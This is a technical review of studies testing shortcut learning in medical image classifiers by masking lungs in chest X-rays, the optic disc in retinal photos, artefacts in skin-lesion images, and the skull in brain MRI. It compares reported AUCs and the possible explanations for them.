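The blanking test hides the lungs and keeps the rest of the image, the reverse of a lung mask. It gives an idea of how much shortcut learning there is but doesn't fix it. Haynes and colleagues tried this on COVID-19 models, using a black box to cover the lungs. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget and colleagues extended the idea to five other chest conditions and to glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve.

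### Five versions of every X-ray

The X-rays came from PadChest, a collection of more than 160,000 images. After dropping side views, unusable images and images without a reliable lung outline, the researchers had 93,203. PadChest supplied both the patients with each condition and the patients without it, so a model could not succeed merely by telling one repository from another, as it could with the COVID-19 collections. The conditions were an enlarged heart, pneumonia, collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs (effusion) and atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. Each X-ray existed in five versions:

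| Version | What stays visible |
|---|---|
| Full | The whole image |
| No lungs | Everything outside the outline of the lungs |
| No lung box | Everything outside a rectangle around the lungs |
| Only lungs | Everything inside the outline |
| Only lung box | Everything inside the rectangle |

Masking the lungs along their outline leaves the heart and the shape of the lungs visible. A rectangular box over the lungs hides both and reveals only the height and width of the area it covers.

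Sourget and colleagues trained a separate DenseNet-121 on each of the five versions of the images and tested every model on all five versions of the held-out images, giving 25 combinations per condition. They also tested the model trained on full images while enlarging the lung outline step by step, which hides more of the surroundings in images without lungs and restores more of them in images with only the lungs.

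### High scores without the lungs

All five models did well on the kind of image they had trained on, with AUCs for effusion ranging from 0.85 to 0.93. The model without the lung box had its lowest AUC, 0.74, for pneumonia.

Some of this could come from who the patients were. However, a simple model using only birth year, sex and beam direction scored 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, well below the image models. The comparison rules out a simple effect of these three attributes, but not of others that the margins of an X-ray might reveal, such as the patient's weight or ability to raise their arms.

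The model trained on full images gave the stranger result. In the first version of the paper, Sourget and colleagues report its AUCs for effusion on three kinds of altered image:

| Test images | AUC for effusion |
|---|---|
| No lungs | 0.86 |
| Only lungs | 0.47 |
| Only lung box | 0.91 |

For the other four conditions, the model also scored higher with the lungs removed than with the lungs alone. For atelectasis and pneumonia, scores from the lungs alone were again near or below chance. The model may be ignoring the lungs, but there are other possible explanations.

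### Disease that a lung outline misses

Effusion is a poor test case for a mask that follows the lungs, because the fluid may lie outside the outline. The "no lungs" image would then still show the fluid, and the "only lungs" image would not. A model that relied only on the fluid would score high on "no lungs" images and near chance on "only lungs" images, close to the 0.86 and 0.47 in the table.

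Lung outlines also miss part of the lung. *Underestimation of lung regions on chest X-ray segmentation masks* (Bombiński et al., 2024) compared standard outlines with CT scans, which show the lungs in three dimensions. The outlines left out about 27% of the lungs' volume because they follow the edges of the heart and diaphragm. An image labelled "no lungs" can therefore still show some lung, especially behind the heart.

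A tight mask also removes information a model could use when researchers retrain it on masked images. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) compared tight masks, loose masks and no mask for five chest abnormalities. A model trained on unmasked images had the best average AUC, 0.794, and loose masks lowered performance less than tight ones. The experiment used held-out images from the same splits as the training images, so the lost information could be signs of disease, shortcuts or both.

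A diagnostic model can also use one disease as a cue for another. Heart failure often causes both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs (effusion), so a visible heart helps to predict effusion. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a generative model that adds a chosen abnormality to a normal chest X-ray. Its developers found that adding one abnormality changed the predicted probabilities of the others in every diagnostic model they tested. For example, adding fluid within the lungs changed the prediction for hernia. They count this as shortcut learning. However, a doctor might use some of the same associations, and a heart that remains visible after masking is not really an artefact.

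Enlarging the outline helps rule out these explanations. If the model had relied on fluid or lung tissue just outside the original outline, its AUC should have fallen sharply as soon as the mask covered them. For most conditions, the largest fall came only when the mask covered most of the image, and the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the image was completely black. An enlarged outline still reflects the size of the original lungs, which might explain the little performance that remained, but much of the useful information evidently lay far from the lungs. The box results support the same conclusion, since the box hides the heart, the silhouette and most of the space where fluid collects.

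### Black lungs and black surroundings

Large black areas can also distort the output of a model trained on complete X-rays, and blackening everything outside the lungs probably distorts it more than blackening the lungs themselves. Healthy lungs already look dark on an X-ray because they contain air, so an image with blackened lungs still resembles a chest, while two lungs on a black background look like nothing in the training data.

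Sourget and colleagues give a rough measure of the difference by comparing embeddings, the lists of 1,024 numbers that represent images just before the network's final layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Full images had an average similarity of 0.90 to their versions without lungs, but only 0.76 to their versions with lungs alone. The average was 0.89 for versions with only the lung box and 0.83 for versions without it.

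These similarities partly reflect how many pixels two versions share, and the researchers warn against reading much into them. But they fit the idea that the 0.47 for effusion on lungs alone was partly due to how unusual the image looked, so that low score is weak evidence that the model ignores lungs. The 0.86 is harder to explain this way, because a distortion unrelated to the disease should push an AUC towards 0.5.

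### A network with nothing better to learn

Early in the pandemic, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) used a cruder version of the test in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. They took three large collections of chest X-rays, one of them of children, and added the small COVID-19 repository that most teams were then using. The repository held 144 suitable images. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, placed a black square of 300 by 300 pixels over the centre, and trained the network AlexNet to identify which collection each image came from.

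The network separated every pair of collections with an AUC of at least 0.92, and the three large ones from each other with an AUC of 0.999. Maguolo and Nanni suspected that it was using contrast and image proportions to identify the collections. They equalised the contrast, trimmed the images to similar proportions and covered the middle with a smaller square, but the lowest AUC was still 0.92. They regard such AUCs as a minimum, because the square also hides any signs of the source beneath it.

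Bassi and Attux doubt that this test shows how a normal model behaves. They argue that a deep network is so flexible that, if researchers delete the relevant information, it may learn tiny peculiarities of a dataset that it would not otherwise have learned. They accept that the experiment proves bias exists in mixed datasets, but they dispute the inference that this bias strongly influences a network that can also use the lungs.

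The objection is sound, and it applies to every model retrained on blanked images. Sourget and colleagues' score of at least 0.85 without the lung box therefore shows that PadChest contains a shortcut, or at least a signal outside that box that no radiologist would expect, but a model trained on whole images might never use it.

The cross-testing is better evidence about a particular model. The model that scored 0.86 for effusion without lungs was trained on images that included them, so it never had to rely on the surroundings. Its score shows that the surroundings alone are enough to keep its predictions useful, but it may also use the lungs when they are there.

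Maguolo and Nanni also tested whether the information outside the lungs would help on a new source. With the centre still black, they trained AlexNet to distinguish COVID-19 images from those in two of the large collections, then tested it on negatives from the third. When all images uploaded by one doctor were kept together in either training or testing, the AUCs were 0.68 and 0.62 for the two mainly adult collections and 0.36 for the children's. The network labelled nearly every image as COVID-19, apparently because it had learned what its two negative collections looked like and classified everything else as positive.

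### Looking for the cue

To identify what outside the lungs predicted disease, Sourget and colleagues used SHAP, a method that covers patches of an image in many combinations and calculates how much each patch contributes to the prediction. For the enlarged-heart label, one SHAP map highlighted a pacemaker and another highlighted the heart itself. A pacemaker doesn't enlarge the heart but, like a chest drain, is a sign of earlier treatment.

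The maps of images without lungs were less informative. They highlighted areas at the edge of the picture, far from the heart or lungs, where the researchers found no apparent reason for the model's response. SHAP would also work poorly for a cue such as scanner noise, which covers the whole image rather than a particular patch.

A radiology resident with five years of experience then read 75 test images, three for each condition and version. The 30 images with the lungs removed contained 35 instances of the five conditions, and the resident found two. Both were in images masked along the lungs' outline, and one was an enlarged heart, which that mask leaves visible. The resident was not told the direction of the X-ray beam and found even full images difficult, so the masks do not explain all the misses. With one reader and so few images, the result supports only the claim that radiologists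 do not ordinarily use the remaining signal. A network might still detect a real sign of disease that doctors overlook.

External data could help here, because a cue peculiar to PadChest should stop working elsewhere. Sourget and colleagues tested all their models on 22,004 images from ChestX-ray14, the US National Institutes of Health collection. The table gives the AUCs by the version each model had trained on:

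| Trained on | Atelectasis | Enlarged heart | Effusion | Pneumonia | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| No lungs | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| No lung box | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Only lungs | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Only lung box | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The models trained without lungs did badly, as the researchers had predicted, but so did most of those trained on lungs alone. Every model was tested on complete images from a new collection, so those trained on masked images could have scored low because of either the new collection or the unmasked images. The table therefore doesn't show whether a lung mask prevents shortcut learning. Only the first row, for the model trained on full images, isolates the effect of the new collection. That model's AUC for effusion fell from at least 0.85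 on PadChest to 0.72.

### Glaucoma without the optic disc

The optic disc is the spot at the back of the eye where the optic nerve leaves. It has a hollow in the middle, the cup, which widens as glaucoma destroys nerve fibres. Doctors judge the disease largely by the size of the cup relative to the disc, so a model should detect glaucoma poorly from a photograph without the disc.

On Chákṣu, a collection of 1,345 photographs from three cameras, Sourget and colleagues' models behaved roughly that way. Each AUC below comes from a model tested on the version it trained on:

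| Version | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.68 |
| No disc | 0.58 |
| No disc box | 0.44 |
| Only disc | 0.78 |
| Only disc box | 0.64 |

Removing the disc brought the score close to chance, and keeping only the disc raised it. The researchers suspected that the disc's outline might itself be a shortcut, although a sound model would also give these results. The size of the disc does not indicate glaucoma unless the cup is taken into account. They enlarged the visible patch around the disc in the glaucoma photographs only, and the smallest enlargement raised the disc-only model's AUC to 1.0.

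The jump shows that the model responds strongly to the edge of the patch. Enlarging the patch also exposes a rim of retina that the model never received in training, so size may not be the whole explanation. It is also unclear how much size contributed to the original 0.78, because real discs don't differ so neatly between healthy and diseased eyes. The box contains everything inside the outline and some retina besides, yet the score with the box was only 0.64. Unless the difference is due to chance, the clean edge made the task easier, so a precise mask can itself add a cue inside the region it is supposed to protect.

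The near-chance scores without the disc are weaker evidence than they appear, because even the full-image model scored only 0.68. A model that learns little from whole photographs may miss a faint signal in the rest of the retina. *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc* (Hemelings, Elen and colleagues, 2021) used ten times as many photographs, 13,551 from a glaucoma clinic in Leuven, and its model reached an AUC of 0.94 on full images. Hemelings and colleagues then covered the disc with a black circle in both training and test images and widened the circle in steps. The disc takes up about 23% of the image's width on average, but with a circle covering 60% of the width, the AUC was still about 0.87.

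The circle's width was the same for every patient, so it did not reveal the size or shape of the disc. The models also kept much of their performance on REFUGE, a public set of 1,200 photographs from elsewhere, where the AUC was 0.87 for full images and 0.80 with the largest circle. The information they used outside the disc was therefore not specific to Leuven.

The network may well have been detecting the disease itself. Nerve fibres run across the retina to the disc, and glaucoma thins the layer they form. Doctors can see this thinning in photographs only after about half the layer has gone, but a network might detect it sooner. When Hemelings and colleagues averaged the saliency maps of their test images, the highlighted areas outside the removed circle lay above and below the disc, on the side nearer the temple. The fibre layer is thickest in these areas, and glaucoma damages them most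 often.

Age is the main rival explanation. Retinal photographs contain a lot of information about a patient's age, and in the Leuven data only 3% of those aged 20 to 39 had glaucoma, against 82% of those over 80. Hemelings and colleagues suggest that age played a limited part because the models' performance exceeded the correlation between age and glaucoma (0.56), but a correlation and an AUC are on different scales. The proportions they report for five age bands imply that a patient's band alone would give an AUC of about 0.78. Age could therefore account for much of the 0.87, though not easily for all of it. The external test on REFUGE doesn't rule out age, which would be just as useful there if the glaucoma patients were also older.

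In a second, more persuasive task from the same study, Hemelings and colleagues trained models to estimate the ratio of the cup's height to the disc's. With the 60% circle in place, the estimates still explained 37% of the variation between images, against 77% for full images. The correlation between this ratio and age was only 0.29, so a straight-line relationship with age would explain about 8% of the variation. The retina outside the disc therefore probably contains real evidence of damage to the nerve.

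Retraining also matters in this task. When the researchers covered the disc only in testing, the model explained 17% of the variation with the largest circle, compared with 37% after retraining. A circle covering 20% of the width reduced the figure to zero, although it hid far less of the retina. Since the larger circle removes everything that the smaller one does, missing information can't explain why the smaller one did more harm. For glaucoma itself, the AUCs with and without retraining never differed by more than 0.03. The effect of an unfamiliar black patch evidently depends on the task and the patch's size, so a team can't measure it once and subtract it from later results.

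To tell whether the glaucoma models detect nerve damage or ageing, researchers would have to compare patients of the same age with and without the disease, keeping the disc covered. An AUC well above 0.5 would then be hard to attribute to age. The same comparison would be useful for PadChest, where researchers could also match patients by beam direction and by whether they had a pacemaker.

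## Skin lesion photographs with ink, rulers and patches removed

Removing artefacts should work best on pictures of skin lesions, because the lesion usually sits near the middle, while the ink, rulers and coloured patches that might mislead a model are easy to recognise and mostly lie beside it. The models in these trials distinguish benign lesions, such as ordinary moles, from either melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, or malignant lesions in general. Most of the pictures are dermoscopic, meaning a doctor took them through a magnifying instrument held against the skin.

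### The same moles with and without ink

Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with gentian violet, a surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) measured how the ink affects a neural network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign moles) before and after marking them, then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs by hand.

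| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the network flagged, and specificity is the share of benign moles that it classified as benign. The ink raised the number of false alarms from 17 to 58, and cropping reduced it to 3. The differences in sensitivity are due to a single melanoma. Every lesion appears in all three versions, so differences between patients can't explain the results.

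The AUC fell by only about 0.05, while false alarms more than tripled. The ink raised the scores of both melanomas and benign moles, so melanomas still mostly scored higher, but many benign moles crossed the network's fixed cut-off. If a clinic marked only some of its patients, the AUC could fall further, because a marked benign mole might then score higher than an unmarked melanoma.

Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was common in the melanoma images used for training. Their crop shows that the extra false alarms depended on something outside the cropped area, and their heat maps suggest that it was the ink. But specificity was also higher on the cropped pictures than on the pictures taken before the skin was marked, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Cropping must therefore have done more than remove the ink. It may have removed other misleading features, or helped by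 making the lesion larger in the frame.

The network was the same throughout, so it would presumably still respond to ink running across a lesion, which cropping cannot remove. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping ink out of pictures intended for a network, which avoids the problem without correcting the model.

### A patch that appears only on benign lesions

The public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), the source of most training images in this field, contains an artefact with the opposite effect. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) report that 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images they downloaded from the archive showed a coloured elliptical patch, but none of the 2,506 malignant ones did. A model that responded only to the patch would rank 46% of malignant–benign pairs correctly and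 tie on the rest, for an AUC of 0.73.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, left the patches in the pictures and trained the network not to use them. Their method is one of several that penalise a model for attending to the wrong area, and it adds a term, weighted by λ, to the loss:

`E = L_prediction + λ * L_explanation`

The second term, L_explanation, is calculated using contextual decomposition, which follows the patch's pixels through the network layer by layer and splits the output into the part that comes from those pixels and the part that comes from everything else. L_explanation measures how far the patch's part is from zero, so the loss rises whenever the patch influences the answer. The method needs the location of every patch. Rieger and colleagues found the patches automatically by dividing each picture into areas of similar colour and selecting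 those that differed strongly from a typical white person's skin tone. This rule would need adjusting for darker skin.

They compared the penalty with ordinary training and with the simpler remedy of leaving images with patches out of the training data:

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Images with patches left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
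| Penalty on patches | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The penalty scored highest, and it beat ordinary training by more than the variation between runs. It scored only 0.01 higher than leaving the images out. Leaving them out requires no outlines or special loss, but it discards almost half the benign examples.

All three models scored higher when the test included images with patches, even the model trained without them, so a shortcut learned from the patches can't be the whole reason. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches tend to accompany lesions that are easier to recognise as benign. The test also could not detect the most dangerous error, clearing a malignant lesion because there is a patch beside it. ISIC had no images of malignant lesions with patches, so a model could rely heavily on the patch without scoring lower.

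### Painting patches out and pasting them in

To create the missing images of malignant lesions with patches, Nauta and colleagues cut patches out of benign pictures and pasted them into malignant ones. They discarded any picture in which the patch overlapped the lesion, leaving 361 pictures. For the opposite test, they painted over the patches in benign pictures with generated skin.

The inpainting generator was originally trained to fill holes in photographs of celebrities' faces, so Nauta and colleagues trained it further on skin pictures without patches. They reused Rieger and colleagues' patch outlines but widened them, because some left a rim of the patch visible. The generator might have extended the rim's colour into the hole and so restored the patch.

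They tested two classifiers, one trained on the original pictures and one retrained after painting out every patch in the training data. The table gives the share of test pictures that each classified correctly.

| Test pictures | Original training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, patch painted out | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, no patch | 0.886 | 0.839 |
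| Malignant, patch pasted in | 0.191 | 0.512 |

Pasting a patch into the photographs raised the number of malignant lesions the original classifier missed from 41 to 292, out of 361. Retraining reduced this effect, but the patch still raised the number missed from 58 to 176.

The retrained classifier's training data contained no complete patches, so it can't have learned from that data that patches mean "benign". Nauta and colleagues checked whether the patches were hiding something important by filling the same areas with generated skin. The generated skin barely changed the predictions, so the patches themselves were responsible for the lower probability of malignancy. The researchers suspect that the classifier behaves unreliably on unfamiliar images, which is plausible but doesn't explain why the probability fell in 93% of the pictures instead of rising in some and falling in others.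 Removing an artefact from the training data taught the network nothing about how to treat it. Training on patches pasted beside both benign and malignant lesions would have given it a chance to learn that they carry no information.

Inpainting may also have introduced a small shortcut, because only benign training pictures contained generated skin. Nauta and colleagues tested for this by painting over random areas of pictures that had never contained a patch. Sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870 for the original classifier and from 0.868 to 0.793 for the retrained one. They consider the two results broadly similar and find little evidence of a new shortcut, but such a shortcut would produce the larger fall seen after retraining. Their proposed solution is to paint over random areas in other training pictures as well.

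In the same check, the predicted probability of malignancy fell for a few pictures when the generated skin covered a ruler. According to Nauta and colleagues, Rieger and colleagues had already noted that rulers are more common beside malignant lesions. Removing the patches had not removed that correlation.

### Classifying a lesion that nobody can see

Researchers at the University of Campinas in Brazil began another series of studies by testing how well a network could perform without seeing the lesion. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) used 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They first blackened everything inside the lesion's outline. Next they covered the lesion with a black box to hide the shape of its border. Finally, they enlarged the box to at least 250 by 250 pixels,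 or about 70% of the 299-by-299 image. They trained a separate network for each version.

In a follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) repeated the experiment with the background removed too. They replaced every pixel outside the lesion with the corresponding pixel of an average training image, so that all pictures had the same surroundings. The table gives AUCs for both studies. All the networks were trained on ISIC, so the Atlas columns are an external test.

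| What happened to the lesion | ISIC | ISIC, average background | Atlas | Atlas, average background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left visible | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Blackened along its outline | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Covered by a box | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Covered by a large box | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

With the large box, the network still had an AUC of 0.711 on ISIC. Bissoto and colleagues compare this with 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists, who saw the whole lesion. But the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 images, so the comparison doesn't show that the network outperforms dermatologists when the lesion is hidden from it.

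The surroundings account for only part of the 0.711 AUC. In the average-background version, nothing of the original photograph is visible around the large box, yet the AUC is still 0.598, so the network must be using the box itself. The box's position depends on the lesion's, and the box is larger for the few lesions too big for the standard size. The smaller box fits each lesion more closely and reveals more about its size, which would explain why its AUC is 0.670 with no original skin visible. Some of the information that seemed to come from the background therefore came from the mask.

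Size is a real sign of melanoma, but photographs of skin lesions have no common scale. A lesion that fills the frame may be large or just close to the camera, so Bissoto and colleagues treat size in these pictures as unreliable. Apart from size, what the background contributes could come from artefacts or from the skin itself. In 2019 they thought useful signs outside the lesion were unlikely, because dermatologists using their checklists would find nothing to assess there. A year later they allowed that the surrounding skin might contain legitimate context.

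Removing the background while keeping the lesion lowered the AUC on the Atlas from 0.835 to 0.771. If the background had contained only shortcuts specific to ISIC, the AUC on this external test set should not have fallen. The two collections may share some shortcuts, or the background may contain useful information. The Atlas also has no hand-drawn lesion outlines, so a segmentation network produced them, and its errors could have removed parts of the lesions.

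To help the neural networks, the 2019 study also gave them experts' outlines of clinical structures inside the lesions in the ISIC images, such as pigment networks. Adding these outlines to the full photograph did not improve the score. Neural networks that received only the structures did worse than those that received only the skin around a hidden lesion. The outlines were fairly coarse, so this is weak evidence about the structures themselves, but it does show how much the neural networks could extract from the rest of the image.

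### Seven artefacts and a test designed to catch them

In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues went through both collections by hand to find out which features the networks were using, and recorded seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, the edge of the gel, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Networks trained to detect these artefacts did so easily, with AUCs on ISIC ranging from 0.71 for gel bubbles to 0.98 for patches even when 90% of the picture was covered.

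But the artefacts correlated only modestly with malignancy, and none seemed strong enough to explain the earlier results alone. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites a conflicting finding, that black frames and ruler marks correlate strongly with lesion type. The strength of the correlation may depend on which part of the archive a team uses. To explain their own result, Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a network might combine many weak cues into a strong one, or might respond to something nobody had recorded, such as a subtle difference between cameras. They think the second is more likely.

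A model that gives up a shortcut usually scores lower on an ordinary test, so Bissoto and colleagues sorted the ISIC images into "trap sets", in which artefacts and malignancy correlate in one direction in training and in the opposite direction in testing. Suppose rulers appear in 70% of malignant images and 30% of benign ones in training, and the percentages are swapped in the test. A model that responds only to rulers then has an AUC of 0.70 on images like its training data and 0.30 on the trap test. A model that uses only the lesion should do equally well on both, provided the lesions are equally difficult.

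They trained networks on the biased half and applied two repairs. One was the average background, and the other was an adversarial method like the one Trivedi and colleagues used on X-rays, but with a separate classifier for each of the seven artefacts instead of one for the source. They also tested the networks on the Atlas, which has dermoscopic images and, for many of the same lesions, ordinary clinical photographs.

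| Network | Repair | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | None | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4 | Average background | 0.558 | 0.724 | not tested |
| ResNet-18 | None | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet-18 | Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Removing the background improved scores on the trap test, by a large margin for the smaller network, ResNet-18, but lowered both networks' scores on the dermoscopic Atlas images. The trap test penalises any use of the seven artefacts, so removing most of them is bound to help. In the Atlas, the artefact correlations are not reversed, so there was less to correct, and removing the background also removed whatever was useful in it.

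Even on the trap test, the score of 0.624 is poor, partly because hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion, where replacing the background can't remove them. The adversarial method doesn't depend on where an artefact is. It raised ResNet-18's scores on both kinds of Atlas image but left the trap score close to chance.

### Random noise in place of skin

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, had more success with a method that changes only the test pictures, as Winkler and colleagues' crop does. It replaces everything outside the lesion with random coloured noise, then crops and enlarges the picture until the lesion fills the frame, which removes information about the lesion's size. The mask is a smooth shape drawn around the whole lesion, so small errors in the outline matter less.

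They used a larger part of ISIC and made the strength of the trap adjustable. At the strongest setting, the correlation between rulers and malignancy was 0.35 in the training set and −0.34 in the test set. The procedure could not reverse every artefact's correlation with malignancy. Patches correlated with benign lesions in both sets, and more strongly in the test set, probably because there were few or no malignant images with patches to choose from. Nauta and colleagues had the same shortage and had to paste patches onto malignant images.

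An ordinary network had an AUC of 0.58 on the strongest trap. When noise replaced the background in the test pictures, the same network's AUC rose above 0.72. It had therefore learned a good deal about lesions from its biased training data, but its predictions followed the artefacts whenever they were visible.

Bissoto and colleagues combined this with a training method called Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so it can neglect a small group. Group DRO sorts the images into groups and works on the one with the highest loss:

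`R = max over groups g of (average loss in g)`

Each group contained one combination of artefacts and diagnosis, such as benign lesions with a ruler, dark corners and no other artefact. Seven artefacts and two diagnoses allow 256 groups, of which more than 90 contained training images. A network that relies on rulers to predict cancer has a high loss on benign lesions with rulers, so training focuses on correcting that error even if the group is small. Group DRO alone raised the AUC on the strongest trap to 0.68, and adding noise to the test pictures raised it to 0.74.

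The results on other collections were much less consistent. Bissoto and colleagues tested the networks on four: PH2 (200 dermoscopic images), PAD-UFES-20 (531 smartphone photographs), and the dermoscopic and clinical images of the Atlas, now called Derm7pt. The full procedure gave a consistent advantage only on PAD-UFES-20 and lower scores on the other three. Without the noise, Group DRO did better than ordinary training on PH2, and also on the clinical Atlas images when the training data were heavily biased. Neither version helped on the dermoscopic Atlas images, even when the training set was made as biased as possible.

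Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to ignore the artefacts on the list rather than to rely on signs of disease in general. They base this on which artefacts each collection contains. PH2 has dark corners and PAD-UFES-20 has ink, both of which were also in the training data, while the Atlas has few dark corners and a different style of ruler. Four collections are too few to establish this conclusion, but it fits the earlier results with patches, where correcting for one artefact left the network vulnerable to others.

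It is harder to explain why the noise lowered most of the external scores. The networks may have performed worse because they had never trained on noisy backgrounds. Bissoto and colleagues doubt this, because the same noise produced their best results on ISIC. But those results came from the strong traps, where the benefit of removing misleading artefacts could outweigh any harm from the noise. When the bias was weak, the noise lowered scores on ISIC too. The researchers favour the explanation that the background contained other spurious cues that also worked on the external collections, so the scores without noise were too high. The noise and enlargement may also have removed real evidence, such as lesion size, which dermatologists use. Training on pictures with noisy backgrounds would rule out unfamiliarity as a cause, but the experiment applied the noise only in testing.

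Later work still builds on lists of artefacts. *EPVT* (2023) treats images with different artefacts as separate training domains and mixes them, using a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles. It reports better generalisation than competing methods on four external skin collections and six biased versions of ISIC. The Campinas experiments and the two patch studies all used convolutional networks, so their exact scores may not carry over to newer models. Nauta and colleagues' pasting test would transfer easily, because it requires only a trained model and a set of altered pictures. A team could use it to check whether a new model relies on any artefact that the team can cut out of one photograph and paste into another.

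## Brain scans with the skull removed

In the X-ray and skin trials, masking usually lowered a model's score on images from its own training sources, but in brain MRI, masking everything except the brain tends to raise that score. Researchers routinely do this with a program that finds the brain in the 3D scan and sets every voxel (the 3D counterpart of a pixel) outside it to zero. This step, called skull-stripping, removes the skull, scalp, eyes and neck.

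Skull-stripping is older than the use of neural networks on brain scans. Fennema-Notestine, Ozyurt and colleagues (2006), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Automated Skull-Stripping Methods Applied to Contemporary and Legacy Images*, explain that it helps other programs align scans and separate types of tissue, and makes a scan harder to trace to a person. In *The benefits of skull stripping in the normalization of clinical fMRI data*, the mean squared difference in brightness between aligned scans and a standard template was 0.13 with stripping and 0.19 without it. *Deep Learning Model for Prediction of Progressive Mild Cognitive Impairment* gives the usual reason for stripping scans before classifying them, which is that the skull is noise and makes a network less accurate.

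### What the edge of the mask carries

A stripped scan has a sharp border where tissue meets black. Like a lung outline, the border reveals the organ's size and shape.

The border also contains the stripping program's mistakes. These programs find the brain largely by differences in brightness, and both ageing and Alzheimer's disease reduce contrast and blur edges. Fennema-Notestine and colleagues compared the results of four programs with outlines that two experts drew by hand on six slices of each scan. Scans of Alzheimer's patients were the hardest to strip, although diagnosis affected two programs less than the others. The sample was small, with only eight of the 32 scans coming from Alzheimer's patients.

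Programs that remove the skull can also repeat mistakes in the same place. *SynthStrip*, which describes a newer program, reports that an older one called ROBEX tends to leave tissue around the eyes and cut away cortex near the top of the brain. If a program makes such a mistake more often in patients than in healthy people, the mistake helps to predict the diagnosis.

Larger studies give some reassurance. *Analysis and validation of automated skull stripping tools* (2006) tested two programs on 296 scans and found that accuracy varied with some characteristics of the person scanned, but the errors were small as a share of brain volume. *Knowledge-Guided Robust MRI Brain Extraction for Diverse Large-Scale Neuroimaging Studies* found no significant difference between diagnostic groups for its own program. But a network might still be able to use a small error that recurs in the same place.

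### Eight versions of 1,980 scans

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, tested whether networks use the border. They used 990 scans of 159 Alzheimer's patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people, matched on age and sex. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a research collection from many hospitals. They warped every scan to fit a standard template and made eight versions of it, four with the skull and four without.

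In each set of four, one version kept its shades of grey and three were black and white. To make these three, the researchers set a threshold as a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter, then turned every voxel above it white and the rest black. If white matter has a brightness of 100, grey matter 70 and fluid 20, a threshold of 13.75% turns all three white, so a stripped brain becomes almost a solid silhouette. At 27.5%, the fluid turns black and reveals the ventricles, the fluid-filled chambers in the middle of the brain. At 41.25%, the image also partly shows the hippocampus, whose shrinkage doctors use as a marker of the disease. All three thresholds remove the contrast between grey and white matter.

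The researchers trained a small convolutional network up to 30 times on each version, using ten random splits of the data and three starting points per split. They kept all of a person's scans in the same set, whether training, validation or test. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage. The Graz columns come from a second test, on scans from the researchers' own university.

| Version | ADNI, with skull | ADNI, stripped | Graz, with skull | Graz, stripped |
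|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 62.5 | 78.1 | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 52.2 |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0 | 81.6 | 69.5 | about 68 |

On ADNI, stripping the skull raised accuracy by 10.5 points. Reducing the stripped scans to black and white then lowered it by at most 3.5 points, so shape alone was enough for nearly all of the performance. The 13.75% row best isolates the effect of the mask, because both versions have lost their internal contrast and differ only in whether the skull is present. In that row, accuracy was 15.6 points higher without the skull.

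In the 41.25% row, the skull was still in place and there was no artificial border, yet the network reached 78.0%, about two-thirds of the way from 71.1% to 81.6%. The small network may simply learn shape more easily when the scan contains less distracting detail, whichever step removes it.

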